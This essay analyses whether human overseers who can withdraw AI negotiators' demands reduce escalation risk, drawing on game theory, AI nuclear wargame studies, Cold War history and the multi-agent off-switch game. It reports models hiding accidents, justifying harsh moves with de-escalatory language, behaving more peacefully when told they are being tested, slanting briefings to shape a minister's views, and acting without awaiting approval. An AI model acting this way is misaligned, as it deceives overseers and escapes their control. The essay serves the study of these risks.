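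| | Boria's stance revisable | Boria's stance locked in |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden's stance revisable** | 49.98, 49.98 | 40, 60 |
| **Arden's stance locked in** | 60, 40 | 49.5, 49.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries do better if both stances are revisable than if both are locked in, and disaster is 25 times less likely. But each AI gains by locking in its stance, whatever the other does, so if each country decides alone, both stances end up locked in. Arden would have a reason to keep its minister in charge only if it could make sure that Boria did the same.

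Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai have debated a broader version of this problem, over whether AIs that follow human guidance can compete with AIs that don't. Christiano starts by assuming that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-term future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. He doesn't think it is really true, but considers it a good enough approximation to work with.

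Christiano listed bargaining as one of the exceptions. In his example, agents with one set of values make up 99 per cent of the world, and the remaining 1 per cent threaten to destroy it unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem was but could imagine it being a big deal. He added that an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, a threat that has more force against people than against machines.

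Dai saw a more basic conflict between accepting human guidance and competing successfully. He argued that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that understands what the user really wants and plans for it with superhuman skill, especially if rivals exploit those mistakes. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where he might notice his opponent gaining a better position but could do nothing about it unless he handed every move to an AI of his own that played simply to win. Christiano thought an AI could first get its user into a strong position and later ask what the user wanted to do with it.

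A minister who can only cancel a demand interferes much less than Dai's chess player, since her AI still plans every other move. Christiano's exception is the greater concern for her, because a threatener that can count on her to give way doesn't have to plan better than Arden's AI.

### When demands stay the same

A minister's ability to back down increases the risk only if the AIs make bolder demands because they expect her to use it. Some clashes might instead happen because an AI makes a rigid demand due to a programming error, or because it learned a standard of fairness in training that its rival doesn't share. If the AI didn't choose its demand with the minister in mind, making her more reliable at backing down won't make the demand bolder.

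Errors and calculation can also occur together. Suppose a flaw makes each AI fix its demand 20 per cent of the time, and the AI otherwise chooses strategically. Without rescue, fixing stops being worthwhile once the rival fixes 5 per cent of the time, so neither AI fixes on purpose, and disaster happens 4 per cent of the time. If each minister cancels half the time, this falls to 1 per cent. Rescue is worse than no rescue only when *q* is between 0.75 and 0.8. If the flaw made each AI fix more than about 22 per cent of the time, rescue would reduce the risk at every level of reliability.

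So the case for retreat is much stronger if most clashes are accidents than if AIs enter them on purpose. It is also stronger if the AIs predict each other badly. The 0.25 per cent risk without rescue depends on each AI correctly estimating how often its rival will fix. Overconfident AIs would clash much more often, so ministers would have more clashes to prevent.

Training can make an AI's demands bolder even if the AI never thinks about rescue. If developers train it in simulated disputes where people call off most clashes, bold demands will tend to earn better results, and training may reinforce them. If the simulations contain no rescue, the AI may learn to be more careful. If both AIs behaved as if nobody would step in, but each minister actually cancelled 90 per cent of the time, disaster would happen only about once in 40,000 disputes. This would be hard to maintain, because the AIs,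 or the people who train them, would learn from every visible rescue to expect another.

People seem to exploit commitments less than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the person making the offer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. A purely selfish responder would have demanded 10 euros, but responders asked for about half. When both people could commit, they settled even more closely around an equal split, and by the later rounds almost no money went to waste.

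Nobody in that experiment could revoke a commitment, so it doesn't show whether people demand more when they expect a rescue. A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, comes closer to testing this. Responders chose a minimum offer and a cost of backing down from it. Those who made their commitments too costly to revoke won larger concessions. But when responders learned what the other side had committed to, they didn't change their own commitments, which suggests that the risk of impasse had little effect on them.

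If AIs behaved like these responders, their demands might not rise much when rescue became more likely, and the power to retreat would provide much of the protection its supporters hope for. But language models may respond more to the risk, since the chance of rejection explained some of the generous offers that Araujo and Uhlig observed. If a human overseer made rejection less harmful, similar models might offer less.

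## Do humans step back from conflict more readily than AI systems?

The argument that human control protects against escalation assumes that a minister will sometimes withdraw a demand that her AI would have maintained. If people and AIs were equally likely to back down, keeping her in charge would add little protection. The two are hard to compare because most of the evidence about AIs comes from simulated crises, while most of the evidence about people comes from history.

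### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In the best-known experiment on AIs, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

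On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to unconditional surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were non-nuclear escalations, from a formal protest to all-out conventional war, and the other ten involved nuclear weapons.

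The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level, counting a game against its own copy twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
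| Full-scale nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

The study's most quoted figure, 95 per cent (20 of 21 games), applies to two findings. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in the same proportion. Press accounts describe the result differently. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to nuclear threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that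 nuclear use was "near-universal".

Nuclear use looks more frequent when counted by game than by decision, because a single strike puts a game among the 95 per cent where it occurred. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the level of tactical nuclear use that came before a game's last turn. The models made about 650 choices in all, so even if both sides had also struck on the last turn of every game, nuclear strikes would make up only about 11 per cent of the choices.

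The more important finding about retreat is that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions or even proposed a ceasefire. The most accommodating choice they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. The models did back down in the sense of reducing their violence or calling off an advance, but they never accepted a worse deal to prevent a disaster, as Arden's minister did at eleven o'clock.

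Nuclear actions and threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action (nuclear signalling or anything more severe), the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. After the use of a nuclear weapon, the figure was lower (the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another). The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them.

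The models handled accidents badly. Accidental escalation happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. The game prompted that side to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever disclosed an accident, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Backing down is most useful in clashes that nobody intended, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping that AIs would resolve such clashes by themselves.

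### What deadlines did to the most restrained model

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. The deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight of its games and won six.

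In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that it would certainly lose otherwise, so it launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that pressure could overcome this. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines included those in which a model's government or whole country faced destruction.

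GPT-5.2's losses support part of the hardline argument. Its opponents learned that it would hold back, so they escalated. Restraint was much safer when both sides practised it. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one side slowly lost territory.

A reputation for retreating can also lead an opponent to dismiss a real threat. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a massive attack. Similarly, if Arden's minister has backed down ten times, Boria may not believe her when she means to hold firm.

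### Was it the models or the game?

Payne's rules gave the models little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side earned points for keeping its cities intact. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so a model that refused to surrender may have been playing correctly. In the river dispute, by contrast, retreating from a clash saves Arden 140 points, because both countries prefer a bad deal to losing their pumps.

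Another rule favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities won no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. Payne hid the numerical values from the models, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that backing down would make allies defect. Another described the model's enemy as about to launch a nuclear first strike and stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". Such instructions very likely had some effect.

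*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a different wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best, and they don't know whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

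They offer their result as an alternative to the explanation by Panda and Reddie (2026), who, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. Both explanations could be right, since a model could have learned mostly coercive strategies but use them only when given a reason to win.

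In the largest recent test, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use than Payne did. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers to these crises. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers recommended either threatening or using them.

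These were single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent to respond and no territory to win. They show what models recommend at one moment in a crisis, whereas Payne's games show where a series of such choices can lead. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats or use rose by at most about 4 percentage points, a small change compared with the one under Payne's deadlines. The difference suggests that alarming wording alone doesn't explain its behaviour in his games, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

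All three of Payne's models now have more capable successors, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of his game with newer models. His 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely. They show that AI systems can go through a long crisis without making even small concessions, but not how often this would happen in a dispute where both sides stood to gain from a deal.

### When people and models play the same game

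Ideally, researchers would test whether people step back more readily than AI systems by giving both the same crisis. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Human vs. Machine*, in which national security experts and language models played a wargame about a confrontation between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested showed some escalation. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

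*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026), a newer comparison, finds no clear gap between humans and AI systems. It used four crisis simulations designed for American university courses, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. Groups of MBA students had played them by choosing economic, security and political actions from a list. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, received the same briefings and lists.

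The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Both groups chose more severe actions as the crises went on, but the students' choices were more moderate. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and de-escalation, even as their actions became harsher. An overseer who judged an AI by its explanations could therefore be falsely reassured.

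The comparison wasn't quite equal. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but under the prompt that Solopova and colleagues published, a model chooses for every government in both rounds at once. This could explain some of the fall in agreement. Students in a classroom also aren't much like ministers in a war.

Even experienced officials can behave differently in a game than in a real crisis. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American wargames and reported in 2018 that the officials and experts who played them were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But in Proud Prophet, a large 1983 American wargame involving senior officials, a conflict in Europe ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. League and Dawson point out that games generally put unrealistic pressure on people to act.

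Games may be a better guide to how AIs behave than to how people do. A player who would be terrified in a real crisis can be bold in a seminar room, while an AI may have nothing to fear in either. Payne suggests that the models' lack of fear could explain why they crossed the nuclear threshold so easily. But treating games as a better guide to AIs assumes that an AI behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, which is doubtful.

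### Can instructions make an AI step back?

Human ministers would be less needed as a safeguard if a few extra words could make an AI as ready to back down as a cautious minister. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried adding such words in a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame, in which a small model, Mistral 7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each action had a score, from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

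Asking the model to think privately about how to de-escalate before it acted cut the average score from 6.37 to 2.76, a fall of 57 per cent. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent, so telling the model about the danger helped much less than making it plan how to avoid it.

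These are large effects for such simple changes, but they come from one small model and ten runs of each version. The countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so we don't know whether a calmer country would lose out to a more aggressive one, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games. All eight countries in their simulation received the same calming instruction, whereas Arden can give one to its own AI but not to Boria's.

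An instruction can lower a model's stated willingness to start a war even if it wasn't meant to. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average over thousands of answers was 20.7. When the question was introduced as a test of alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3. Every model's rating fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from about 27 to almost zero.

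The sentence worked mainly by making the models give less weight to their chances of winning and to support at home. It didn't clearly make them give more weight to civilian deaths. It is encouraging that a prompt can restrain an AI, but worrying that a model that seems peaceful in a safety test may be more willing to fight when nobody mentions a test. None of these instructions has been shown to make a model accept a loss in the middle of a war, which is harder than deciding not to start one.

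### Petrov and Cuba

People who favour human control often point to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the warning.

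Petrov's case shows the value of a person who doubts a machine, but he didn't back down in a dispute. He had made no demand or threat, and his country lost nothing by accepting his judgement. His decision is closer to spotting the error than to giving something up to a rival whose threat is real, as Arden's minister has to do.

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a better comparison. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. After almost two weeks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders accepted less than they wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Payne's 21 games contain no equivalent of either leader's concessions.

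But people also escalated the crisis, or pushed to. Khrushchev had created it by sending the missiles in secret. Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb Cuba and then invade, without knowing that Soviet forces there already had tactical nuclear weapons. Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded, the Soviet Union should consider a nuclear strike to eliminate the danger for good. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, the US Navy was trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

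Whether humans stepped back in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis depended on who was in charge. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had several days to think and could send each other messages, so the crisis is weaker evidence about how a minister with only an hour to decide would act.

### The price of retreating in public

Kennedy kept his promise about the missiles in Turkey secret partly because he expected it to harm him politically. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer when they make a public threat and then retreat. James Fearon argued in 1994 that the prospect of this damage helps leaders make believable threats, since a leader who would suffer for backing down is less likely to bluff. Audience costs work like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, with voters as the third party. They also make a human overseer less free to retreat than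 the case for human control assumes.

It isn't clear how large these costs are. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. In a 2011 study of real crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found little sign that such costs had mattered much. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to allow a retreat, and the public cared more about whether the policy was good than whether the leader had been consistent.

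An AI negotiator could raise or lower these costs. A minister might find it easier to disown a threat that an AI made overnight than one she made herself on television. But if she had announced that her AI would never yield, cancelling its demand would look like going back on her own word as well as dropping the demand. Fearon's argument suggests that a threat she could easily disown would be easier to retreat from but less believable, though there seems to be no direct evidence on this.

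The models in Payne's games often reasoned as if they faced audience costs too. Claude, for instance, argued that if it backed down, every rival would see that pressure worked. It had no voters to answer to, but it had read in its instructions that other powers were watching.

### When people held on too long

People have made the same argument in real wars. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that 70 per cent of the American aim in Vietnam was to avoid a humiliating defeat. The United States sent hundreds of thousands of troops and kept combat forces there until 1973. By then, more than 50,000 Americans and a far larger number of Vietnamese had died.

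A person can also step back and then change his mind. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II approved the general mobilisation of the Russian army, then cancelled it the same evening after receiving a telegram from the German Kaiser. His ministers and generals thought delay was more dangerous than escalation and pressed him to restore the order, which he did the next day. Germany declared war on Russia two days later.

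The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't prove that people step back when it matters most, because luck could account for much of it. If there had been ten crises as dangerous as the one over Cuba, each with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had about a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten. The historical record may also overstate human restraint, since few historians might have survived a crisis that ended in nuclear war. Payne similarly suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because every crisis so far has ended without their use.

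Selection also skews the record in the other direction, because disputes that governments settle quietly in the first week rarely become famous crises. The best-known cases therefore leave out many of the times when people backed down early. Nobody can estimate from these cases how readily people back down, or compare that estimate with results from a handful of simulated games.

The evidence shows that some people will accept a painful concession to prevent a catastrophe and that some AI systems won't when the rules reward winning, but it doesn't show that a typical minister would back down more readily than a typical AI. With no deadline, GPT-5.2 was more restrained than Kennedy's military chiefs. A minister's main advantage may be that she can care about things her AI's instructions leave out. An AI told to win the dispute has no reason to accept 40 per cent of the river, but a minister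 can accept it if she decides that the pumps matter more.

### A minister with an AI adviser

A minister in a future dispute would probably have more help than Petrov, who decided nearly alone. She might rely on an AI to tell her what Boria had done and what her options were. Jensen and colleagues expect language models to influence the decisions of nuclear-armed states in this way even where people keep the final say. A person who relies on an AI to understand a crisis may end up about as willing to back down as the AI is.

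Suppose Boria's AI jams one of Arden's pumps because of a software fault. Payne's models consistently treated such accidents as deliberate. An AI adviser that did the same would tell the minister that Boria was testing her. That would give her a reason to hold firm that she wouldn't have had if she had telephoned Boria's government. Petrov could reject his computer's warning because he had radar to check it against and knew that the system was new and unreliable. The minister would need a similar source of information that didn't come through her AI.

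Asking the AI again wouldn't be enough. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis to the same model five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. A minister could keep asking until she got the advice she wanted, whether she was inclined to fight or to retreat.

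## When would human intervention fail to stop an escalation?

An AI that tries to do what its overseers want has good reason to ask them before it does anything irreversible, such as starting a war. But in their series for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni list six situations in which consulting the overseers wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. Each situation violates an assumption behind the argument that humans can prevent catastrophe by backing down.

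### Nobody notices in time

Human overseers can back down only if they notice a clash before anyone carries out a threat, and there may be no overseers left. Suppose an earthquake kills Arden's cabinet the day before the Friday deadline. The water minister's last message told Arden's AI not to let Boria push Arden around, which she meant as encouragement. The AI can't ask her what she meant, so it takes the message as an order to hold at 60 per cent, and it attacks at noon.

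The Soviet Union planned for the death of its leaders when it built Perimeter. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, Perimeter's sensors monitored for an attack, and the system then waited a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none came, it passed the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer on duty. This left more room for human judgement than the guaranteed launch Hammond and colleagues describe. But the officer would have been in a bunker with no superiors to consult and perhaps little idea of what had happened outside.

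Overseers can also be alert but too slow to intervene. Suppose Boria's cyberattack takes four minutes to spread through Arden's pumping stations, and Arden's AI can stop it only by striking back within the first minute. The minister needs ten minutes just to understand what is happening. Automated trading contributed to a similarly fast crisis, the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes. Share prices recovered afterwards, but ruined pumps would have to be replaced.

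How often humans run out of time to intervene depends on the kind of crisis. Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a leader deciding whether to launch on warning of an attack might have only minutes, while other nuclear decisions could take days or weeks. Perimeter was partly meant to relieve this time pressure. In theory, Soviet leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait to check whether a warning was real.

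Overseers may also stop watching because the AI has done well so far. Suppose Arden's AI has settled 400 disputes over fishing permits without an attack, and the minister, who used to approve every demand, now lets it act alone. An AI that caused a disaster in one dispute out of 134 on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of such a record. At that rate, a disaster in the next hundred disputes would be more likely than not. The record is even weaker evidence of how the AI would handle a dispute over a river if such disputes differ from those over fishing.

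In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) list this misplaced trust, known as automation bias, among the dangers of automating nuclear weapons. They worry that the next officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine.

### The overseers decide to fight

Consulting a human overseer doesn't stop an escalation if the overseer tells the AI to go ahead. The protection depends on overseers preferring to back down, and an AI could weaken that preference without meaning to. Suppose Arden's AI has written the minister's briefings for two years. It has learned that she pays more attention when they make Boria look treacherous, so it writes them that way. By the time of the river dispute, she would rather lose the pumps than give Boria anything, and she says yes when the AI asks whether to attack.

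Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni still count this as a failure, because the minister who first deployed the AI would, on reflection, have forbidden the attack. In practice, corrupted values could be hard to tell from an honest change of mind, since Boria might really have become more treacherous.

An overseer with sound values may also choose to fight because an earlier decision about an AI's design left her no better option. Suppose that years ago Arden saved money by buying a negotiating AI that outsiders can't inspect. Boria's government now fears that if it accepts 40 per cent of the river, Arden will use the extra water and money to build a dam and take the rest. Arden has no such plan, but its AI can't prove this. If keeping 40 per cent is worth 40 to Boria, losing the river for good −150 and ruined pumps −100, Boria does better by fighting once it puts the chance of a dam above about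 74 per cent. Its minister can consult everyone, think carefully and still order the attack, because she can't undo Arden's choice of AI.

### Giving up control in order to be believed

In the remaining situation, overseers hand a decision to an AI so that they can't take it back. Suppose Arden's minister announces on Monday that nobody, including her, can now stop Friday's attack, and she lets Boria's engineers inspect the code. They tell her that Boria made the same arrangement on Sunday. She has four days left and badly wants to retreat, but she has given up the power to cancel the attack, so even an obedient AI can't help her.

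A person overseeing an AI can't stop an escalation if the AI no longer controls enough to call off the punishment. She might give up that control because she fears rivals will exploit her ability to back down. The more they exploit it, the more she stands to gain by giving it up.

Schwartz and Horowitz apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Leaders have long tried to make nuclear threats believable by reducing their own control. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the authority to launch in various circumstances. But a person still had to decide to fire, and that person might reconsider. An automated system would attack even if doing so was irrational, unless its programmers had told it to take that into account. A leader who switched one on would therefore come closer to giving up the ability to back down.

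A survey of more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public tested whether this works. Respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with a nuclear attack if it intervened. Some were told that Russia's leaders would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others that an automated system would attack if it detected an intervention.

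According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, a news summary of the findings, the public was over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons if the threat was automated, and Members of Parliament were about 9 per cent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. These effects are moderate, and most people took the same position either way. The politicians also weren't clearly more likely to believe that Russia would attack, so it isn't clear that credibility made them readier to back down. Unlike in a real crisis, they also risked nothing by choosing to defend Estonia in a survey.

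Whether a leader would gain by automating a threat depends on what would happen without it. With the river payoffs, if Arden could have had an even split, an irrevocable threat is worthwhile only if Boria yields more than 15 times in 16. If Arden is already losing and expects to end up with −90, the threat is worthwhile if Boria yields more than one time in 16. An effect of the size found in the survey would rarely change Arden's decision in the first case and would hardly be needed to justify the threat in the second.

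In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch, because such systems can malfunction or be hacked. They worry most that a country might be tempted to do so if it was losing a conventional war, or if it feared that a stronger enemy would kill its leaders before they could respond.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical that leaders would hand launch decisions to AI, especially authoritarian leaders, who dislike delegating important decisions to anyone. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. This is a good reason to expect leaders to keep control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for a cyberattack on pumps, which a leader might be happy to leave to an AI.

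Automated threats could also backfire. An automated nuclear threat increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament, compared with a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. A government that won a dispute by making an automated threat might face a better-armed opponent in the next one.

Arden could instead bluff, claiming that nobody can stop the attack while the minister secretly keeps an override. This would be safer than a real lock because she could still use the override if the bluff failed. But Boria knows she has good reason to keep one, so it may not believe her even when she is telling the truth. To convince Boria, she would have to prove that no override exists anywhere, which is much harder than showing that a particular piece of code works as she claims.

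AI may make it easier to prove a commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The same tools would help two sides prove that they meant to keep the peace, so their development would be hard to oppose. But once they exist, a minister who wants to be believed will find it harder to justify keeping a human override.

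### Two AIs that defer alone but not together

In all six situations, the AI is willing to do what its overseers want. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that an AI's willingness to defer to a human can depend on which other AIs are present.

They build on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An AI can take some action immediately, wait for a human to approve or forbid it, or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to both the AI and the human, and switching off is worth zero. The human knows *u*, but the AI can only estimate it. If the AI waits, the human can block the action when *u* is negative. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is therefore never worse than acting immediately.

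Real people do make mistakes, so in the model the human approves the action with probability

*e*^(*u*/*β*) / (*e*^(*u*/*β*) + 1)

where *β* measures how erratic the human is. When *β* is 1, the human wrongly forbids an action worth 1 about 27 per cent of the time. The AI's estimate of *u* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that the AI prefers to wait as long as

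|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

An AI defers more when it is less sure of an action's value (higher *σ*) and less when its overseer is more erratic (higher *β*). If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the AI waits for the overseer when its average estimate of the action's value, *μ*, is between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if *μ* is higher and switches itself off if *μ* is lower.

In the paper's example with two AIs, a marketing manager oversees both. Each AI can launch one advertising campaign and can override her to do so. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent, so together they are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with *σ* and *β* both equal to 1. The table shows each AI's expected payoff, with the first AI's listed first.

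| | Second AI launches | Second AI waits | Second AI scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First AI launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First AI waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First AI scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other AI's campaign is ruled out, each AI prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48. But when both campaigns are possible, the first AI does slightly better by launching if the second waits (0.41 against 0.39). Once the first launches, the second prefers to launch too (0.10 against 0.03). So both launch without asking the manager, and each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

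Each AI believes the other's campaign would lose money. If it waited, the manager could choose to run only that campaign, so it launches its own to prevent this.

Both AIs in this game receive the same profit as the manager and disagree only about which campaign will produce it, so the second AI isn't a rival like Boria's. The two AIs also share a single overseer, know each other's beliefs, and choose at the same time without being able to talk or make commitments.

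The result also depends on the manager sometimes making mistakes and on the campaigns affecting each other's value. An AI would lose nothing by waiting for a manager who always picked the best option. If running both campaigns were worth exactly *u*₁ + *u*₂, AIs that each deferred when alone would also defer together, however many there were.

In the example, 0.48 is only just inside the range where an AI defers. A small interaction can push an AI out of that range. Suppose an AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4, and running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. Alone, the AI waits, but if it expects the other AI to launch, its own launch is worth 0.55, so it no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the payoffs, and they regard it as the norm.

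The game doesn't predict what Arden's and Boria's AIs would do, because they have separate overseers and conflicting interests. The paper leaves separate overseers to future work but says they would probably make the problem harder. Its result applies more directly within Arden, where one minister might oversee both an AI that negotiates and an AI that runs the country's cyberweapons. She could test each alone and find that it always waits for her approval, then discover during the crisis that neither waits. The premise that the AI obeys would then be false.

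### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have thought harder about human control over the use of AI in nuclear weapons decisions than over any other use of AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a statement, told War on the Rocks (2026) that it was a valuable first step but that much work remained.

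Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification. The Chinese account of the meeting added that AI must stay under human control.

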